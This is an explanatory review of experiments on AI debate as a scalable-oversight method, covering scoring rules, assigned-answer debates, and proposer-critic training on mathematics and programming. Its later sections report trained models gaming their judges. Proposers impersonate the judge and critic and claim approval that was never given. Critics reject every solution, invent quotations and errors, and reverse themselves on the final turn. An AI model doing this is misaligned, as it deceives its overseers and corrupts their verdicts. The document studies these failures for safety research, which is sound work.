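Replacing the logarithm with another proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, would not help, because debater A would receive −(1 − *p*)², which is also highest when the judge is certain of A's answer. To make honesty optimal, the experimenter would have to score A's own stated probability against the true answer.

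In most debate training, the scoring rule doesn't apply to the judge either. A fixed model judge receives no score, so the honesty of its probabilities depends entirely on its earlier training.

Prover–estimator debate ties one player's reward to its own stated probabilities. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the prover gains by correctly predicting inconsistencies between the estimator's probabilities in one round and the next, and the estimator loses the same amount. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities. Unlike a debater rewarded with *p*, the estimator therefore has a reason to avoid errors that the prover can predict.

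### When the reward still favours truth

A reward based on the judge's confidence can still favour truth if the judge is easier to convince of true positions. Suppose a model can choose which answer to defend. If its best case for the true answer would leave the judge's probability for that answer at 0.75 after the opponent's reply, and its best case for a false answer would reach only 0.70, the model gets a higher reward by defending the truth. If the false answer could reach 0.80, the same reward would favour the falsehood. Using the log or logit of the probability would not help, because 0.80 would still give a higher reward than 0.75.

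The model also has to find a convincing argument for the correct answer during training. If it can't solve a problem, the highest-scoring answer it produces may be wrong but persuasive, even though a correct one would have scored higher.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied this condition mathematically. In their model, two debaters give numerical answers *a*₁ and *a*₂ and then take turns revealing facts. The first debater's reward is

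|*f̂* − *a*₂| − |*f̂* − *a*₁|,

where *f̂* is the judge's final estimate. A debater does well if its answer is close to this estimate and the opponent's is far from it. The true answer does not appear in the formula, so debaters have a reason to give it only if the arguments bring the judge close to the truth.

The judge updates its beliefs perfectly, and the debaters can't lie about the facts. If each debater can reveal *N* facts and the answer depends on at most *N*, the best strategy leads to the true answer, because either debater alone could reveal every relevant fact.

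With fewer turns, even this ideal judge may not be enough. Suppose the question is whether three fair coins show an odd number of heads, and each debater can reveal one coin. After seeing two coins, the judge still considers odd and even equally likely, so the best answer for both debaters is 0.50, although the true answer is either 0 or 1. Even with two turns each, a debater who wants to keep the judge at 0.50 can reveal only irrelevant facts, and the other can't reveal all three coins alone.

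The evidence on whether the condition holds for language-model judges is mixed. Khan and colleagues found that as debaters became more persuasive, they improved more at arguing for correct answers than for incorrect ones. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), however, self-play training raised the judge's acceptance rate for a model's answers to school mathematics problems from 72% to 94%, while the share of answers that were correct stayed at about 20%.

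## Optimising debaters who are assigned an answer

Much of the hope for debate training comes from four experiments in 2023 and 2024. In each, researchers made debaters more persuasive and checked whether the judge became more accurate. The debaters were models such as Claude 2, GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3-8B, which newer models have long since surpassed. All four experiments assigned debaters their answers, so the results concern only judge accuracy.

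Results before these experiments were mixed. Arnesen and colleagues recount two studies from 2022 in which people debated QuALITY questions for one or two rounds. The debates did not help human judges who had a short time to look at the passage. Bowman described a more ambitious plan in which the human judge would learn alongside the debaters by finding out which verdicts had been right.

### The first training runs

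Anthropic tried a version of this plan in 2023, with a language model as the judge. In earlier attempts the debaters hardly engaged with each other, so the researchers cut the debate to one statement from each side. Neither debater saw the other's statement, so each had to guess which objections to answer. The task was hidden-passage QuALITY, with 1,586 questions for training and 500 for testing.

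One model wrote both statements, and the reward was the difference in the judge's logits. Training made the debaters more persuasive, and later versions beat earlier ones. Choosing the best of several statements by the judge's confidence added a further gain.

The researchers also trained the judge in parallel to predict the correct answer from the two statements. Its accuracy on the test questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained the same way but shown only the questions and answers, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had not just become better at guessing without the statements. Both of the first judge's scores are averages over the same mix of weaker and stronger debaters, so the rise shows that training improved the judge but is little evidence of whether better debaters helped it. Training a judge this way also requires questions with known correct answers.

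The researchers found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy, and suspected that the models were still too weak for one to appear. The difference in skill between the two sides did matter, because a stronger debater could often win with the wrong answer. The trained judge was less susceptible to this than the untrained one.

In early runs with a fixed judge, the debater learned a stock opening that swayed the judge. When assigned the wrong answer, it began by granting that the right one might look correct at first glance, then said that a closer look favoured its own. This habit stopped being a problem once the judge was learning too. The three experiments from 2024 all optimised the debaters against a fixed judge, so they did not have this protection.

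### Selecting the most persuasive arguments

Khan and colleagues optimised their debaters without training them. For the main results, a debater wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a copy of GPT-4-Turbo used log probabilities to pick the most persuasive one. This copy could not read the passage. The main judge was also GPT-4-Turbo, so the method came close to optimising arguments against the judge.

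By changing the underlying model and the amount of selection, they made 20 debaters and had them compete in a tournament. They summarised the results as Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A debater with rating *E*₁ should beat one with rating *E*₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

GPT-4-Turbo with 16 samples was rated 141 points above Claude 2.1 without selection, so it should win about 69% of their debates.

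Each debater also received one rating for its performance with correct answers, *E*ᶜ, and another for its performance with wrong ones, *E*ᴵ. When it debates a copy of itself, the side with the correct answer should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(*E*ᶜ − *E*ᴵ)/400)),

which is the judge's accuracy. An advantage of 100 points for the correct side gives an accuracy of 64%, and 200 points gives 76%.

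According to the formula, the judge's accuracy rises only if debaters improve more with correct answers than with wrong ones. If optimisation raised both ratings by 100 points, the debates would be more convincing but accuracy would not change. Khan and colleagues did find that the correct side's advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters were stronger. The same trend appeared with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, although GPT-4-Turbo had selected the arguments.

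In the headline result, GPT-4-Turbo reached 76% accuracy. This closed roughly 60% of the gap between its accuracy without help and the 92.5% it reached when it could read the passage.

In consultancy, by contrast, more selection made consultants with wrong answers more persuasive relative to those with right answers, and the judge became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback had already made the models better at defending correct answers than wrong ones, so selection had more room to improve the arguments for wrong answers. The debaters came from the same models, which suggests that seeing an opposing case protected the judge in debates.

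Part of this contrast, however, comes from the choice of judge. Arnesen and colleagues point out that the judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time, which limits its accuracy to 60% regardless of the arguments. A judge that agreed less often would have made consultancy a harder baseline to beat.

It is also unclear how much of the upward trend in debate is due to optimisation. The underlying model was the best predictor of a debater's rating, so the trend partly reflects the difference between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. A more capable model may find better evidence, for reasons unrelated to pleasing a judge. Arnesen and colleagues call the trend ambiguous among debaters at the level of GPT-4. GPT-4-Turbo also became no more persuasive when Khan and colleagues increased the number of samples from 16 to 32.

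Another experiment used the base version of GPT-4 as the selector and kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Accuracy was lower, and it rose less clearly with the debaters' skill. This result is mildly encouraging, because if selection had mostly exploited the judge's weaknesses, a different selector might have raised accuracy. But the base model had a severe position bias, and it may simply have been bad at picking arguments.

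People also judged debates by some of the weaker debaters, and their judgments were less accurate than for GPT-4-Turbo's debates. They were about equally accurate for debates by Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, although the two debaters' ratings from model judges were 139 points apart. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them, so a rating from a model judge is an imperfect guide to how a debater would affect a human judge.

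### Tasks without a hidden passage

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks and hid a text from the judge in only three. The other six included mathematics, logic, science questions and questions about images. In these, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so the debaters could help the judge only by being better at the task. This study is separate from the 2026 training experiment on mathematics problems.

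The judges were prompted to give only answer 1 or answer 2, not probabilities. The experimenters still used best-of-N, but the debater model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did not provide log probabilities, so they showed it four of its own arguments and asked it to pick the most persuasive. They preferred this model as the selector because they expected it to be the best judge available. As a result, the arguments were not selected for how well they would persuade the weaker models that gave most of the verdicts.

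Debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every task. Results were mixed in the more demanding comparison with a judge that answers alone, without the passage.

| Judge | Effect of debate when the passage was hidden | Effect of debate on text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No gain | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate | Slightly more accurate |
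| Gemini 1.0 Pro | More accurate | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | More accurate | Less accurate |

The results for the two judges of intermediate strength are the most informative for scalable oversight, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and the debaters were no stronger than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debate made no significant difference on the image questions.

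When a passage is hidden from the judge, a debate can easily help because the judge has almost no other information. With nothing hidden, the judge can already give an answer without the debate, and the debate has to improve on it. Kenton and colleagues found that on tasks with nothing hidden, the debaters' ratings were close together and judge accuracy hardly varied with them. On the hidden-passage tasks, stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts, though the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had reported. Every debater did better when assigned the correct answer, but on the tasks with nothing hidden, this advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's skill.

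Choosing the best of four arguments (best-of-N sampling) raised the debaters' ratings but did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The researchers took this as a mildly negative sign for training, which best-of-N is meant to approximate.

They also read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve came from a set of logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical mistake. The debater arguing for the right answer had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use the point. The other 12 came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Half of those questions were ambiguous enough for the debater arguing for the wrong answer to choose a reading that supported it, so more debate would not have settled them.

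Asking the judge to reason before its verdict either made no difference to its accuracy or reduced it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning and disregarded better reasoning from the debaters. They also suspect that language models' usual training prepares them to answer questions rather than judge debates, and they suggest fine-tuning models to judge.

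A further analysis is closer to how people would use debate. The researchers kept only the consultancy transcripts in which the assigned answer was the one the model would have given if asked directly. They applied the same filter to one side of each debate. The model's preferred answer was correct on 88% of the hidden-passage questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions. In consultancy, the judge was about as likely to accept the preferred answer when it was wrong as when it was right. The judge rejected wrong answers much more often in debate than in consultancy, although it also rejected more right ones. Rewarding the model for persuading the judge would therefore have reinforced its existing mistakes more in consultancy than in debate. Nobody had optimised these models to choose answers that the judge would accept, so we can't tell from this analysis whether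 the difference would last through training.

### Training by self-play

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show that training debaters to win could make a judge more accurate. They fine-tuned a version of Llama-3-8B on speeches by people and by GPT-4-Turbo, then trained it on debates against itself using their modified preference training. The reward was the plain probability from the judge they had fine-tuned on human verdicts, and the preference training never used the true answers.

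The starting model won 31% of its debates against other versions from the same training run, and the final model won 67%. In direct matches, the final model beat the starting model 82.5% of the time. On 433 test questions, judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher when two copies of the final model debated than when two copies of the starting model did (*p* < 10⁻⁶). Training the consultants did not produce a similar gain in judge accuracy.

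The rating formula from the earlier tournament allows a rough comparison of these gains. Winning 82.5% of matches corresponds to an improvement of about 270 points, though this is somewhat too high for a single debate because each match covered two debates with the answers swapped. If accuracy rose from about 75% to 79%, the correct side's advantage grew by only about 40 points. Most of what the debaters learned therefore seems to have helped them argue for right and wrong answers alike, with slightly more benefit for the right ones.

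That surplus appeared on both easy and hard questions. The researchers asked the starting model to pick the answer it would rather defend and counted a question as easy if it picked the correct one, which it did 66% of the time. The judge was much less accurate on the hard questions, but stronger debaters helped there too. If the whole gain had come from questions the debater could already answer, there would be less reason to expect debate to help with harder problems.

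### What the replies added

To find out why debate did better than consultancy, Arnesen and colleagues built two stronger versions of the consultancy baseline. Ensembled consultancy averages over two consultancies with opposite answers. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches in one transcript, much as in a debate, but neither consultant has seen the other's case. The judge's accuracies below are averaged over all stages of training.

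| Protocol | What the judge reads | All questions | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | Both sides, with a chance to reply | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Single consultancy and debate differ by 9 points, and 7 of those don't depend on replies. Giving the judge a case for each answer accounts for 4 points, and letting it read the two cases side by side accounts for another 3. The other 2 points separate double consultancy from debate. They may not come from the replies either, because the debaters and the consultants were trained differently. On the hard questions, this gap was larger, at almost 4 points.

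A separate test supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained another model for single-round debates, in which both sides speak at the same time and neither can reply. The judge was as accurate with these debates as with the two-round ones.

The second speeches did contain what looks like rebuttal. In one transcript, the debaters argue over whether a family in a story is travelling for missionary work or for money. Debater A says that B's case relies on misinterpreting one character's words, and B says that A's case relies on misinterpreting another character's. A judge who can't read the story can't easily tell which claim is right.

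The other 2024 experiments also showed little benefit from extra rounds. In the tests by Khan and colleagues, model judges did best after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate with more. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. When human judges reached the wrong verdict in Khan and colleagues' debates, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations in 67% of cases and had failed to respond properly to its opponent in 26%. Better debaters might therefore use their replies more effectively.

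The original case for debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judges in these experiments gained mainly from comparing two bodies of evidence, so the results neither confirm that claim nor count strongly against it.

Arnesen and colleagues argue that an opponent can still be useful during training, even if the judge learns little from the replies. An unsupported claim may look worse beside a well-supported one, which makes repetition and bluster less rewarding. They base this on what the two kinds of model learned to do.

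### A judge the debaters had not trained against

By the end of training, the debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words than at the start. The consultants' speeches contained 70% fewer, although this figure varied so much that the trend is barely significant. In the final consultant model, 98% of the quoted material in the second speech had already appeared in the first.

The researchers then showed speeches from different stages of training to an untrained GPT-4o, which had not been used to compute the reward. The debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, so training that made them more persuasive to one judge also made them more persuasive to the other. For the consultants, the correlation was only 0.51. The consultants seem to have learned habits that worked particularly on the training judge, as one would expect if they were exploiting it.

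The comparison is good evidence that the debaters did not win by exploiting quirks of a single judge, but weaker evidence that they won by being informative. Both judges were OpenAI models from the same period and may have shared many weaknesses, and a rhetorical trick that fooled both would also produce a high correlation. The 4-point rise in accuracy, which the researchers measured with the training judge, is more direct evidence that the debates favoured the truth.

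### How much the verified quotations explain

In all the experiments where more skilful debaters clearly made judges more accurate, software checked the debaters' quotations against a text. Khan and colleagues tested how much this mattered. The judge gained from reading quotations alone and, in both debate and consultancy, did worst when debaters could argue but not quote. In a survey, 13 out of 16 human judges also said they based their decisions mostly on the quotations.

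The checking gives the correct side an advantage, because a debater with the right answer can usually find a passage that supports it, while one with the wrong answer has to find a real passage that happens to mislead. Kenton and colleagues interpret the results this way and conclude that the verification contributed more to accuracy than the arguments did. They doubt that people supervising a much more capable system would have such a tool.

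Accuracy also seems to rise with debater skill in the experiments where more skilled debaters quote more. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, and the debaters that Arnesen and colleagues trained learned to quote almost twice as much. In both cases, accuracy rose with skill. In Anthropic's runs, the amount of quotation stayed roughly constant during training, and the researchers found no strong link between skill and accuracy. The experiments differ in too many other ways to establish the cause, but the pattern fits the idea that the reward favoured truth because it favoured checked evidence. Without the checks, debaters might have learned from the same reward to produce more evidence of any kind, including invented evidence.

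Khan and colleagues accept the limitation but don't think it rules out useful debates. They expect such debates to rest on verifiable evidence, such as trusted sources, experimental data in physics or simulators in mathematics. They add that a model may know things it can't easily cite, and that debates about a scientific literature would involve far more evidence than debates about a short story.

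The models' earlier training may also have helped the correct side. Companies had trained these models to be honest, and Khan and colleagues found that debaters assigned a wrong answer would often concede. A concession makes the judge's task trivial, which inflates the judge's accuracy. To reduce the problem, they revised their prompts and used the most tempting wrong answer to each question. They warn, as do Kenton and colleagues, that results from models that tend to be honest may not carry over to models that are trying to deceive.

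### The dispute over how far the results extend

One commenter liked Khan and colleagues' paper but thought the abstract overstated the result, because it reported that debate consistently helped models and people answer questions without mentioning that the questions all came from one reading task. The commenter also objected that the debaters' only advantage over the judge in this task is knowledge, whereas future systems may also reason better. Since attempts on other tasks had failed, the commenter thought readers should conclude that the researchers had found a case in which debate works. Another commenter complained that the title presented the outcome of some experiments as a general rule, and suggested changing "leads" to "led".

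Valentine, a co-author of the paper, agreed that debate needed testing in other domains and promised to add caveats to the abstract. Khan and colleagues kept the title but revised the abstract, which had said only that the weaker models lacked the necessary information. It now adds that these models are "otherwise as capable" and names the reading task before the finding.

According to Valentine, the group had first tried, without success, to improve a model's answers by having it judge debates between copies of itself, with nothing hidden. He said the transcript mostly added noise where the model already did well, and the debaters didn't know enough to make a good case where it did badly. He considered this weak evidence against debate, because the group had spent only a few weeks on it and hadn't trained any models. He also thought it was the wrong test, since the purpose of debate is to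 help a weaker judge supervise a stronger model.

He said he would become less optimistic about debate if a new generation of debaters was much better than GPT-4 at some task and debates with nothing hidden still did not help GPT-4 judge their answers. The 2026 experiments on programming and logic problems come close to this test with newer models. Debate beat consultancy for three out of five pairs of models, which suggests that whether debate helps depends on the pair.

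Valentine called best-of-N a reasonable approximation to a moderate amount of reinforcement learning, but said that real training would apply much more optimisation pressure. He also expected people who knew their judge was a language model to try strange strategies, and would not have been surprised if these broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. He would not have counted that as evidence against debate, because the models of the time were much easier to fool than people. But it is a serious concern for anyone who wants to use a model judge's confidence as a reward, because a debater trained hard enough may find the same strategies.

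Experiments that assign answers also leave out a problem that Julian Michael raised in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. A model that writes its own answers may produce two wrong ones, and Michael said that researchers had hardly explored how a judge should choose between them so that its choice improves the model.

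## Optimising a model that writes its own answer against a critic

Debates with assigned answers can't show whether training improves the answers a model chooses for itself. In 2026, researchers therefore turned to debates between a proposer, which writes its own answer, and a critic. After training, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind keep the proposer's first response and discard the critic and any rebuttals. The proposer's accuracy is therefore the measure that matters, and the critic is useful only if it improves the proposer's reward.

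This setup lowers the standard for the critic. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case whatever the facts, and they would accept a critic that lies as long as the proposer's answers were still correct. But if the judge believes a lie about a correct answer, the proposer gets less reward for that answer.

A critic is also useful in practice because it guarantees some disagreement. Wells and colleagues found that two debaters who chose their own answers often gave essentially the same solution, and then agreed with each other or argued about minor details.

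### Selecting answers with nested best-of-N

Arcadia Alignment studied this setting without training any models, by applying best-of-N to both sides. For each question, the debater model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longer debates, 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge gave every transcript an answer-token probability. The experimenters used these probabilities to score each solution against the critic, then selected among the solutions. They could strengthen the selection on either side without generating new text.

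Suppose a judge gives one solution 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30 after three different critiques, and another solution 0.55 after each of its three. If the critic is not optimised, each solution's score is its average, and the first solution wins by 0.60 to 0.55. Now suppose the critic draws two critiques at random, with replacement, and uses the more damaging one. The first solution's expected score falls to 0.47, so the second wins. This change helps if the critique that led to the 0.30 found a real error, and does harm if it was a bluff.

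The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B. The 28 questions were programming problems, visual puzzles and theorems to prove in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Sonnet had solved each question in more than 5% and at most 60% of its attempts, which left room for improvement.

Selecting answers by the judge's scores, without a critic, raised accuracy on the visual puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, stronger selection raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reduced this effect on the programming problems and the Lean proofs, where the win rate fell and accuracy rose.

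A rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles, but on the Lean proofs it lowered accuracy and raised the win rate. Since longer debates use more computation, the experimenters also gave a proposer without a critic as many extra thinking tokens as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on the Lean proofs.

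By contrast, optimising the critic by choosing the most damaging of ten critiques gave about the same proposer accuracy as using its ordinary output. Optimising the rebuttal also added little. Results were similar on 30 questions chosen more randomly. Arcadia Alignment does not rule out a small effect, because estimates for stronger selection rely on fewer critiques and are therefore noisier.

Results also varied between questions, which the average does not show. On five of the ten programming problems, optimising the critic helped because stronger critiques more often identified inputs on which a program failed. One program had to compute the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree with *N* arms of length *M*. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the one example it checked. The judge gave the program a score of 0.59 after a critique that found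 no failing input, and 0.00 after another that tried two arms of length one.

The second critique claimed that the correct answer for this input was 4, while the formula gave 6. The correct answer is 5, so the input does expose the error, but the critic got the answer wrong and still convinced the judge completely. On another problem, optimising the critic lowered accuracy. Even the strongest critique there contained no working counterexample, so there was no better evidence to select.

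A follow-up analysis in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's post compares two ways of using many sampled critiques. Averaging the judge's score over them had a large effect, while picking the most damaging one had little effect except on programming problems with a rebuttal. The study's fixed critic is therefore stronger than it sounds, because each solution's score is an average over 50 critiques from that critic.

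The group considers best-of-N strong enough to be informative, because it changed win rates by more than 20 points and sometimes revealed exploitation of the judge. But it only selects from text the model already produces, so the proposer can't learn a trick on one question and reuse it on the next. The debaters also had no hidden reasoning, so a critic would often raise and withdraw several objections in front of the judge before it found a real flaw, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it.

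### Critics that learned to attack every solution

Wells and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train both the proposer and the critic on difficult questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Both were Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. In the shorter debates, the critic replied once to the solution. In the longer ones, the proposer could answer the critique, but the critic had the last word.

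Proposer accuracy on held-out questions rose in every run. With the weak judge, it rose most when the reward came from the true answers, less with debate, and least when the judge rewarded a proposer without a critic. When the Qwen model was also the judge, the runs ended with similar accuracy, because that judge could classify solutions almost perfectly from the start and a critic could improve its judgments only slightly.

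After about 50 training steps in the longer debates, the weak judge's accuracy fell sharply, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, for example by insisting that it was not a complete proof. In the longer debates, the critic first agreed with the solution, then declared it incorrect in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger judge's accuracy fell in a similar way, but more slowly.

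The proposer kept improving while the judge rejected more of its correct answers. This is possible because reinforcement learning depends on how a solution's reward compares with the average. Suppose half of a proposer's solutions are correct, and the judge at first accepts 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. After the critic learns to pressure it into rejecting solutions, whether or not they are correct, the judge accepts 30% and 5%. Judge accuracy has fallen from 75% to 62.5%, but a correct solution still earns 0.125 more than the average, down from 0.25. The proposer can still learn from this difference, though it would disappear if the critic persuaded the judge to reject everything.

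The result is tentative because each curve comes from a single random seed and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the comparison without a critic. Kenton and colleagues are also concerned that some of the improvement may have come from the Qwen model learning to work within its limit of 768 tokens per response. They think Wells and colleagues set this limit to weaken the model artificially, because it had nearly mastered the dataset before training.

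Wells and colleagues blame the design of the game for the critic's behaviour. The critic gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one, and it also speaks last. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that a critique is baseless, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They had not yet tested either idea.

### Training on the judge's votes

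The strongest evidence that a critic can limit judge exploitation during training comes from Kenton and colleagues. They trained a proposer, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below the judge's but soon exceeded it.

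One model played both proposer and critic, and half of each training batch went to each role. The judge voted eight times on each solution, always after seeing the same critique, so the vote share averaged out some of the judge's randomness but not the critic's.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge's votes after a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
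| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic raised peak accuracy by 2.1 points, which is about 45% of the 4.7-point gap between training on the judge's votes alone and training on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak. They acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

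They consider what happened after the peak more important. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts kept matching the true answers for much longer. Someone training on questions without known answers could not tell when accuracy had peaked, so they would not know when to stop.

The critic also made training slower. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer to write solutions.

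### What the proposer learned without a critic

Without a critic, the proposer learned to write as if the judge or the critic had already approved its solution. It did this in about 90% of its responses when training was 30% complete and in nearly all of them by 60%. The proposer also relied on unproven shortcuts, used authoritative language and sometimes declared the problem itself flawed.

In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a pile in numerical order during the day, and a secretary types them from the top. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the remaining letters. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch, which gave 2⁷ = 128 orders. It then made up comments from the critic and judge, including that the critic could find no flaws, and predicted an easy win. The judge accepted the answer.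 The correct answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or might receive it after typing some of the others.

As training went on, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and its checks became more superficial. The training changed only the proposer, so the proposer's new way of writing must have caused the judge to check less.

In a separate experiment using only a fifth of the training problems, Kenton and colleagues found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. They suggest that the judge makes similar errors on many problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, the proposer could learn a trick from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool, then use it on all the others.

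When the researchers added a critic, the proposer no longer impersonated the judge, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic often pointed out real gaps. In one debate, the proposer based its answer on the smallest value a quantity could apparently take. The critic objected that no permitted numbers could produce that value, and the judge confirmed this before ruling against the proposer.

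The critic also learned to quibble about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These objections sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. Under the default prompt, the critic was supposed to be honest and confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but hardly ever did later. Prompting it to give the strongest evidence against the solution led to the same behaviour, so the reward seems to have mattered more than the instructions.

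### Why the critic needed a word limit

These results depended on limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 visible words, though its hidden reasoning could be longer. The critic lost reward in proportion to how far it exceeded the limit. In preliminary runs without a limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. All three limits gave similar accuracy, but at 150 words the critiques became more aggressive, used bold text and sometimes dominated the debate.

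Kenton and colleagues think the critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before deciding how to attack it, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible objection. This advantage can be useful because the proposer must write a very convincing solution to win. But besides identifying real mistakes, the critics wrote in capital letters and demanded that the judge reject a supposedly catastrophic error.

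A word limit is a crude remedy because it also restricts honest criticism. A subtle mistake in a proof may take more than 150 words to explain, and the judge may miss it if the critic has to leave out a step. Kenton and colleagues expect a critic to exploit the judge unless some rule restrains it. This exploitation is easy to notice even without knowing the correct answers, because the critic's win rate approaches 100%.

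Another proposed defence is to use several judges, which may have different weaknesses. The evidence for this is weak so far. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, no way of combining model judges significantly improved accuracy, even with more judges. Those experiments used fixed debates, so they don't show whether several judges would be harder to exploit during training.

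### A weaker judge and a second chance to reply

To test how much the results depended on the judge's ability, Kenton and colleagues weakened it by removing its hidden reasoning and shortening its responses, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the proposer exploited this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the proposer's accuracy, and letting the proposer reply to the critique slowed it further. With both a critic and a rebuttal, the proposer reached nearly the same accuracy under the weakened judge as it did under the ordinary judge with only a critic.

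The rebuttal helped the weakened judge but not the ordinary one, which remained reliable without it. By contrast, removing rebuttals made almost no difference in the tests of five debater–judge pairings described earlier. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about those tests, cautions that rebuttals might still be useful in training.

The extra turn did not make the debates more honest. Against the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. The proposer's rebuttal used capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading a rebuttal, and the proposer's first response improved. The researchers had hoped that both sides would learn to argue differently, and neither did, but they call these changes a tentative positive sign.

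### Debaters prompted to mislead

In another test, the proposer was prompted to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first it followed this instruction, though not always skilfully. One response included "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Accuracy started much lower than usual, but training raised it to a similar peak, with or without a critic. By then the proposer was ignoring the prompt and solving the problems normally. As before, the judge remained reliable for longer with a critic.

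This is probably because a correct solution was easier to defend than a deliberate mistake. Without a critic, this proposer also took longer to exploit the weakened judge, because it spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore the prompt.

Kenton and colleagues then prompted both debaters to mislead the weakened judge. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge accepted many of them. The proposer still reached about the same peak accuracy as with ordinary prompts. As in the experiment by Wells and colleagues, a dishonest critic made the judge worse but did not stop the proposer from improving.

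This is a mild test of misalignment, because training can easily teach a model to ignore a prompt that asks it to behave in a certain way. A model that had acquired a lasting goal of deceiving people might respond differently to the same reward. The two debaters might also cooperate to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues assume that the models are not misaligned enough to do this when debate training begins.

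### Variants that failed

Kenton and colleagues also tried to prevent exploitation without a critic. In one variant, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it judged better, in the hope that a correct solution would help it recognise the error in a wrong one. The proposer exploited this judge faster than one that read a single solution, because the judge often chose for reasons unrelated to correctness.

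Another variant made the proposer write short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. The researchers suspect that the formatting rules took effort away from the mathematics. Preliminary debates in which the judge could declare a draw also did no better than training without a critic.

They then investigated why the critic stopped improving early in training by keeping the solutions fixed and training the critic with the true answers. The critic learned to tell right from wrong solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly itself, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The model could therefore recognise errors, but had difficulty using that ability to get correct verdicts from the judge. The judge may have been too inconsistent to give a clear training signal,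 or may have responded too little to the critic's arguments.

### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment found that a fixed critic improved the selected answers and that optimising it added almost nothing. Kenton and colleagues report, in a single sentence about preliminary experiments and without figures, that fixed critics did no better than no critic, or did worse. They conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Wells and colleagues did not test a fixed critic, so their experiment can't resolve this disagreement.

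The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their disagreement. The right-hand column describes Google DeepMind's main training runs, and the preliminary runs may have differed.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed critic compared with no critic | Usually better | Similar or worse |
| Tasks | Programming, visual puzzles, Lean proofs | Competition mathematics |
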